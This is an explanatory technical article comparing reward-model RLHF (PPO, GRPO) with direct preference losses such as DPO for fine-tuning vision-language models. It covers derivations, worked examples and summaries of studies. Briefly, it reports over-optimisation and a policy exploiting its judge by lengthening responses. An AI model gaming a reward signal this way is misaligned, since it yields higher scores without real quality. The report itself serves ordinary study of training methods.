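# Reward models and direct preference losses for fine-tuning multimodal models

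## Two ways to train a model on preferences

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative AI models. Developers collect judgements about which of two outputs is better and use them to change how the model responds. Researchers developed most of the methods on language models and have since applied them to multimodal models, which take in or produce images, video or audio as well as text.

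Most of this work uses one of two families of method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then adjust the main model so that its responses score highly. Direct preference losses skip the reward model and train the main model directly on preference judgements. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same objective that RLHF optimises. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, stresses that the two families learn from the same data. They differ in cost, flexibility and how training can fail.

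### The starting point

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces a text response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference fine-tuning normally follows pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) treats imitation and preference learning as complementary, because imitation teaches a model to carry out instructions, while comparisons between responses help when several are valid and people prefer some to others.

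Mathematically, the model is a probability distribution, called the policy. Given an input $x$, here the image and the prompt together, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy drifts from it.

The training data are preference pairs. Suppose a photo shows a bicycle leaning against a brick wall, its basket empty, and the prompt asks for a description. One response is "A bicycle with an empty basket leans against a brick wall." The other is "A bicycle leans against a brick wall, with a small dog in its basket." A labeller marks the first as chosen ($y_w$, for "win") and the second as rejected ($y_l$, for "lose"). The second response contains a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. Both responses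 are fluent and plausible, so a reader could not detect the error from the text alone.

### From pairs to a reward model

Labellers do not always agree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following language model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A useful account of preferences therefore has to give probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people choose one response over the other:

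$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one image and prompt changes no predicted preference. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the preference pairs do not determine how scores for one image compare with scores for another. InstructGPT shifted its reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, which fixes the overall level but not the level for each prompt.

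To build the scorer, developers typically start from a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next token and add a linear layer that outputs a single number at the last token of the response, a design that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) sets out. A multimodal version takes the image as input too. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over the pairs:

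$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is ordinary binary classification. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also saved computation.

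### Optimising the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers look for a policy that scores well without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A penalty that is too weak can lead to over-optimisation, in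 which further training keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective directly, because a response is a string of discrete tokens and no gradient flows back through sampling. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and one round goes roughly as follows.

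The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each response, and the score arrives only at the last token, as *Safe RLHF* (2023) explains, while the KL penalty applies at every token. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response onwards. Comparing the reward with that estimate gives an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each token, positive where things went better than expected. The policy update then maximises an average of terms that *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) writes as

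$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, say, a good token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. The clipping keeps any single batch from moving the policy too far.

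*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study on text models, initialised the value model from the reward model and used $\beta = 0.05$. With larger reward models of 70 billion parameters, the study found that a lower $\beta$ of 0.0325 worked better, which fits earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to over-optimise.

Because drift adds up over tokens, the per-token penalty also tends to be larger for longer responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* warns that this could keep a model from learning long chains of reasoning, and it adds a small reward for length to offset the effect.

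Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it with two complaints about PPO: the value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes the group as its own baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

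Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are about +1.7 for the successful response and −0.6 for each of the others. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. The update keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

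### Deriving the DPO loss

The practical motive for a direct method, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can badly damage the policy that learns from it. DPO removes the need for a separate reward model by solving the KL-regularised objective analytically.

Take any reward $r$. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one expectation (leaving out the arguments $x$ and $y$ for brevity):

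$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r - \beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the log of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. That denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Call its actual sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

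$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

This leaves $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$ to minimise. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy, then, is the reference model reweighted by reward. How sharply depends on $\beta$: at $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000. The formula is useless as a recipe, though, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The trick in DPO is to run it backwards. Taking logs and rearranging expresses the reward, in the same shorthand, through the policy that is optimal for it:

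$$r = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z(x)\big)$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both responses answer the same image and prompt, and so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fitting it to the observed choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

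$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the log-ratio, which measures how much likelier training has made a response. The formula is the reward-model loss again, with $\beta h_\theta$ where the score used to be. That quantity is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution costs no generality, since every reward function has an equivalent of this form that predicts the same preferences and has the same optimal policy. (The derivation does assume a policy free to take any shape and preferences that follow Bradley-Terry, which real training satisfies only approximately.)

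Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)$, where $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight is near one for pairs that these rewards rank in the wrong order and near zero for pairs already well separated in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues tried the update without this weight, and the model's summaries degenerated into the word "when" repeated over and over.

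### One pair, both ways

In the bicycle example, suppose a reward model scores the accurate description 1.2 and the one with the dog 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person chooses the accurate description is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$.

DPO uses log-probabilities from two models instead of scores. If $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +5 for the accurate description and −5 for the other, the implicit rewards are +0.5 and −0.5. Their difference is again 1.0, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

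| | Reward model | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | score 1.2 | log-ratio +5, implicit reward +0.5 |
| Rejected response | score 0.2 | log-ratio −5, implicit reward −0.5 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Preference probability | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Although the numbers are equal, only the DPO policy has changed. The reward model now orders the pair correctly, but reinforcement learning has yet to begin. The DPO policy started as a copy of the reference model, with both log-ratios at zero, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. It now gives the accurate description about 148 times its original probability and the other description about 1/148 of its original probability. Over a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 148 amounts to raising each token's probability by about 5%.

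Log-ratios of −5 and −15 would give the same loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. The loss therefore does not show that the accurate description has become less likely than it was before training.

### What each method needs

| Method | Models in use while the policy trains | Sampling during training | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | policy, reference model, reward model, value model | yes | preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone |
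| Reward model, then GRPO | policy, reference model, reward model | yes, a group of responses per prompt | preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | policy, reference model | none | preference pairs |

PPO's four networks can differ in size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even with a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training reward models at the larger size could be unstable. DPO can save more memory than the table suggests. Because the reference model and dataset are fixed, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model.

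Sampling often takes the larger share of compute time, because the model generates a long response one token at a time. But the reinforcement-learning stage can use prompts that nobody has labelled. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and PPO then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. DPO on a fixed dataset cannot use an image and a question unless they come with a labelled pair of responses.

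In the DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, people compare two responses sampled from the reference model, but developers often want to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so that the reference model gives reasonable probability to the dataset's responses.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for vision-language models. They rate reinforcement learning as flexible but resource-intensive and sometimes unstable, and DPO as simple, stable and light on resources but highly dependent on preference data and limited to binary pairs. DPO can go beyond pairs, though, since Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for full rankings. The dependence on preference data comes from how DPO is usually run, as the loss itself can be used with pairs from any source.

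### Three separate choices

"RLHF versus DPO" sounds like one decision, but it bundles three.

Preference-training methods differ partly in where the training signal comes from. It may come directly from human preference pairs, from a reward model trained on such pairs, or from an existing model acting as judge. In one multimodal study that Nguyen and colleagues survey, the reward for a caption comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and text into a shared space. The reward is 50 times the similarity between the encoded image and text, minus 10. The signal may also be a verifiable reward, which a rule computes without any learned preferences. For maths, the rule can check whether the model's answer matches the known one. For object localisation, it can measure the precision and recall of the model's answers, and for a model that plays Blackjack from images, it can give a reward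 of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Such rules take little compute and are transparent where success is easy to define, but they are very hard to write for something like the quality of a description.

Another choice is the loss. It can be the clipped objective used in PPO and GRPO, the DPO loss, or one of DPO's many variants, such as Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which has been used to train some vision-language models.

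The remaining choice is between offline and online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses generated beforehand, while online training uses responses that the current policy generates as it learns. A fixed set becomes less useful as the policy changes, because the policy's typical mistakes change too and the old pairs no longer contain them.

*DeepSeekMath* makes nearly the same division, into data source, reward function and algorithm. Its overview of methods lists DPO with responses from the initial SFT model and a rule as the reward function, and GRPO with responses from the current policy and a learned reward model. Because all three parts differ, a difference in results between these two entries can't be attributed to the loss alone. The paper also reports a more controlled test of a method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. With the loss and the correctness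 check unchanged, sampling those answers from the current policy instead of the initial one made little difference early in training but clearly improved results later.

Online DPO shows that the choice of loss can be separated from the choice of training data. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the direct loss but replaced the fixed dataset with pairs generated during training. At each step, the current policy generates two responses, a language model picks the better one, and the loss is computed on that pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that other direct losses can be used in the same way.

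A reward model can also label the preference pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an off-the-shelf reward model to score several newly generated responses to each open-ended prompt, then took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For maths problems, they used an answer checker and paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, skipping prompts where all the responses were correct or all were incorrect. They thus used the same DPO loss with both learned and verifiable rewards, without human labelling during training. They also compared degrees of online training by varying how many training steps passed before the model generating responses received the latest weights.

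The maths experiments changed one thing at a time, so their results separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training online. The starting model solved 47.4% of the problems in Math500, a standard test set. Offline DPO, which uses responses generated before training, reached 53.7%. Online DPO reached 58.7% and online GRPO 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Refreshing the generating model only every 100 steps did just as well, at 58.9%. Moving from offline to online therefore added about five points, while changing the loss made no measurable difference. These results come from one text-only model of 8 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ in size for models that answer questions about images.

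PPO and GRPO need responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it, so they don't naturally work offline, whereas DPO can train on responses from any source. Turning scores into pairs also discards information, because the label is the same whether one response scored slightly higher than the other or much higher. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes online AI preferences for this reason. It instead uses the judge's numerical scores to weight supervised fine-tuning on fresh responses, without a pairwise loss or reinforcement learning.

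Online DPO also loses some of DPO's advantages. It requires sampling responses during training and a judge to evaluate them, which the policy can exploit. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on open-ended tasks, responses grew longer as training went on because the reward model tended to score long answers higher.

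## What the mathematics says about when the two methods differ

In theory, fitting a reward model and optimising against it produces the same policy as minimising the DPO loss. The proof depends on assumptions that real training violates, and which method performs better depends on which assumption fails.

### When the two methods agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, set out the conditions. Both methods fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same preference pairs, with the same reference model and the same β. They then share their optimal policies if:

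- the reward model can represent exactly the reward functions that the policy can represent implicitly;
- the policy class, meaning the set of policies that the network can represent, contains the policy with the lowest DPO loss of all;
- every stage of training reaches its exact optimum.

The proof amounts to a change of variables. By the DPO derivation, the optimal policy for the reward model that best fits the preference pairs has an implicit reward that predicts the same preferences, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. No other policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the pairs better than the best-fitting reward model.

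Swamy and colleagues add an argument from information theory. The reward model learns only from the preference pairs, and the responses that the policy samples later add no new human judgements. Training a reward model first can therefore lose information about preferences but can't create any. If RLHF performs better in practice, the reason must be one of the broken assumptions.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims that the equivalence also needs a good reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the chosen response 1,000 times less likely than the rejected one, the true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The RLHF-optimal policy improves the odds by a factor of 2.7, so the chosen response is still about 370 times less likely. The paper argues that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases. Its own equations don't support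 this when labels are plentiful and follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the DPO loss is then lowest when the log-odds have shifted by exactly the reward difference divided by β. That is the RLHF optimum, whether or not the shift reverses the order. The example does show a weakness of both methods, which is that the trained policy may still favour the rejected response. A falling DPO loss means only that the policy favours the chosen response more than the reference model did.

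### Responses that no pair contains

The equivalence holds for any amount of data, but with limited data many policies share the lowest loss, and the theorem does not determine which of them training will produce.

Suppose an image has three possible descriptions, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A with B. The table gives the reference model's probabilities and two policies that training might produce.

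| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.11 nats |
| Second policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2 | 2.10 nats |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. DPO's loss on this pair depends only on how much the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed, here from 1.25 to 2. The implicit rewards differ by $\beta \log(2/1.25) = 0.47\beta$ under both policies, and at β = 0.1 both have a loss of 0.67. Yet the first policy stays close to the reference model, while the second gives very little probability to either of the responses that people compared.

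The RLHF objective does distinguish these policies, because its KL term averages over everything the policy might generate, including C. At β = 1, moving to the second policy incurs a penalty of 2.10 reward points, which only a high score for C could offset. If the reward model scores A 0.47 points above B and C midway between them, the optimal policy is about (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), close to the starting policy.

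But the reward model was not trained on C either. If it wrongly scores C about 5.5 points above A, the optimal policy is the second one in the table. Both methods therefore have to extrapolate to C, and they do so differently. In RLHF, the reward model assigns C a score and training samples from the policy, so C turns up during training, where developers can notice it and have people judge it. In offline DPO, the probability of C is a by-product of updates to A and B, and no term in the loss constrains it. Online DPO regains part of RLHF's advantage, because a policy that drifts towards C will generate C, and a judge will compare it with another response.

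It is unclear how much of the practical gap this explains. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that offline direct methods need broader coverage of possible responses than online RLHF does. They also cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap with online methods.

### Pairs that always go one way

If nine people in ten prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log 9, or about 2.2. If all ten prefer A, the predicted probability has to reach 1, which the logistic function approaches only at infinity. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap between the rewards grows, and B's probability approaches zero relative to A's. β is the one setting meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but raising it slows the growth of the log-ratios without limiting them.

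Ordinary datasets label each pair only once, so every pair appears unanimous. Even if 73% of people would choose A, the single label records a 100% preference for one response. Azar and colleagues based Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a direct loss from 2023, on this argument. IPO minimizes the squared error between the gap in the two log-ratios and a fixed, finite target.

A reward model has the same problem because it trains on the same kind of loss, but its developers can stop training early, check and rescale its scores, and then choose β for the policy. DPO learns the rewards and the policy in one run. With either method, the gaps usually stay finite because training stops early and one set of weights has to fit every pair. When they don't, the result can be worse than B vanishing. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards grow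 without bound and even the preferred responses end up with almost no probability.

That last result looks odd, since DPO's update pushes the chosen response up as well as the rejected one down. But both pushes act on the same weights. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

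The change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected one's is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response still loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. With $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 2$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 5$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 unit, the rejected one's falls by 3, and the loss improves. This can happen when the two responses are similar, such as two descriptions of the same bicycle, and the rejected one has the larger gradient. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

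A chosen response can lose probability during DPO training without anything being wrong. In the RLHF optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of average over all responses to the prompt. "Chosen" means only that a response was better than one alternative, so a mediocre description that beat a bad one should lose probability to good ones. The loss of probability is harmful when it goes to worse responses instead, but the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

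### Policies that cannot express the true reward

More data would fix the problems described so far, but another would remain even with unlimited data. Unlike the idealised policy in the DPO derivation, a real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out the consequence. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth lies outside the family it can represent. In that case, Gopalan and colleagues prove, DPO finds the implicit reward $r$ that minimises

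$$\sum_{x,a,a'} n_{x,a,a'}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,a,a'} \,\|\, p^{r}_{x,a,a'}\big)$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability that people prefer response $a$ to $a'$, $p^r$ is the probability that $r$ implies, and $n$ counts how often the dataset compares the two. If the policy can express the true reward, the counts don't matter, because the sum can reach zero. If it can't, they decide which errors DPO accepts.

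The example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. It can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to match people's tendency to prefer the first. For β = 1, this gives the following.

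| | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Best policy in the class, given the true reward | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even with clean labels, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, θ would have moved in the right direction.

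The example is deliberately tiny, whereas real policies have billions of weights. It also assumes that RLHF's reward model has learned the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and compare the methods under different combinations of limits on the reward model and the policy. They still assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

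| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class does not | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

When the reward model is the weak part, DPO avoids the damage by not using one. When the policy is the weak part, RLHF can still search for the best policy the model can represent, and Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO cannot always do as well, even with a sampling scheme designed for it. In the bottom-right cell, RLHF and offline DPO tie if the reward model can express exactly the policy's implicit rewards, and online DPO can then beat both. A limited policy is therefore not enough to make RLHF better, because the reward model also has to capture something that the policy's implicit reward cannot.

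Shi and colleagues checked the pattern on GPT-2 Large, a text model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output head. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak and also when both were, though in that last setup the reward model was more restricted than the policy.

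Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that don't alter the RLHF optimum, so they can account for parts of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain over DPO is large, but the experiment didn't include an RLHF run, so it isn't evidence that AuxDPO recovers what a reward model would have provided.

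### Whether judging is easier to learn than generating

Shi and colleagues expect that in a real language model, the policy is more likely to be the weak part than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. The optimal probability of a token depends on the rewards of all the continuations that might follow, weighted by their likelihood under the reference model, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

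They turn this into a result about sample size using an artificial task, in which responses have two tokens and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token. From $n$ pairs, a reward learner can reduce its squared error to about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least about $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, these rates differ by a factor of 14. The faster rate needs an estimator that searches over small sets of features, which takes a lot of computation. A computationally efficient estimator is guaranteed only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is weaker than DPO's $d/n$ once $n$ is large. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. In their GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model did pull ahead of DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank.

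Swamy and colleagues reach a similar view by elimination. They trained Pythia text models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss throughout, so differences could not come from the optimiser. For the online runs, they trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and on the same human pairs as offline DPO. The policy then generated 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the new pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO, and it improved even a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

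They then tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples merely ease optimisation. The gain also persisted when all the training pairs came from one narrow source. The remaining explanation was a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks a rule that recognises good answers is simpler than a policy that produces them. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, training the reward model first yields a simple rule, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for rules of that kind, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies.

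If this hypothesis is right, the advantage should vanish where judging is no easier than generating. When Swamy and colleagues cut the summaries to two words, online training added at most about one percentage point to the win rate. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, online training added nothing. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is decisive, because two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method, and a reward model that isn't given the reference summary may be bad at predicting ROUGE-L. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

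### How well the two kinds of reward generalise

A DPO-trained policy can rank responses by its implicit reward, so researchers can compare it directly with a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how its policies would generalise to new kinds of data, though early results looked similar to PPO's.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. They used three text models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons on the held-out pairs, but in over 90% on the other datasets. The margins were modest, with the implicit reward losing 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most.

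The implicit reward's disadvantage carried over to policies. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO on freshly generated responses, labelled by either the explicit or the implicit reward. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction benchmark rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the generation-verification gap doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank less accurately, even though the implicit reward belongs to a model that must also generate. An implicit reward measures how much likelier a response has become, so it can rank correct answers first while they remain extremely rare. With β = 0.1 and a margin of one point, correct answers need to become at most about 22,000 times likelier. If the reference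 model produced one in a trillion attempts, the trained policy would produce one in 45 million. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check and hard to find. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but its policy never generated a valid route. Swamy and colleagues' account of the trained policies remains possible, but it can't explain the lower ranking accuracy.

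Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that an implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response. If only the scoring layer is trained, one training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to $h \cdot (h_w - h_l)$, where $h$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ represent the new, chosen and rejected responses. New responses that are close in meaning to the chosen one therefore gain reward, whatever words they use. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Making "bicycle" more likely at some position makes "bike" less likely there, so a paraphrase of the chosen response can lose reward.

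In a controlled test, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four hand-written statements of agreement over four of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases of those statements. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance, so training had reversed their ranking. A broader test with six text models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave more mixed results.

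| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward, accuracy | Implicit reward, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

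The third row shows that explicit rewards don't always generalise better. When trained on chat and tested on maths and code, the implicit reward was ahead by ten points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Lin and colleagues tested neither code nor reasoning tasks, which may be why they saw no such reversal. The two studies' results also differ on held-out chat data, where Lin and colleagues found a near tie.

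### When the prompt contains an image

The experiments in these studies used text, so what follows about multimodal models is inference. The same algebra applies, except to preference pairs that have the same response but different images. The two $Z(x)$ terms then belong to different inputs and don't cancel, so the derivation of the standard DPO loss doesn't hold.

Equal expressive power is harder to assume. Developers may freeze the part of a model that encodes images, and if its output is the same whether or not the bicycle's basket is empty, no preference loss applied to the rest of the network can teach the policy to tell the difference. A reward model built on the same frozen encoder has the same limitation, and in that case Shi and colleagues' table shows that either method can win. If the reward model uses a different encoder, a better one could give RLHF a real advantage and a worse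 one could favour DPO.

The generation-verification gap probably varies by task. The answer to a counting question can be a single token, such as "seven", but checking it means counting the same objects, so judging should be hardly easier than generating. A long chain of reasoning about a diagram seems more like the summaries on which Swamy and colleagues found a gap. Image descriptions fall in between, since a judge can check one claim at a time but still has to identify what the image shows.

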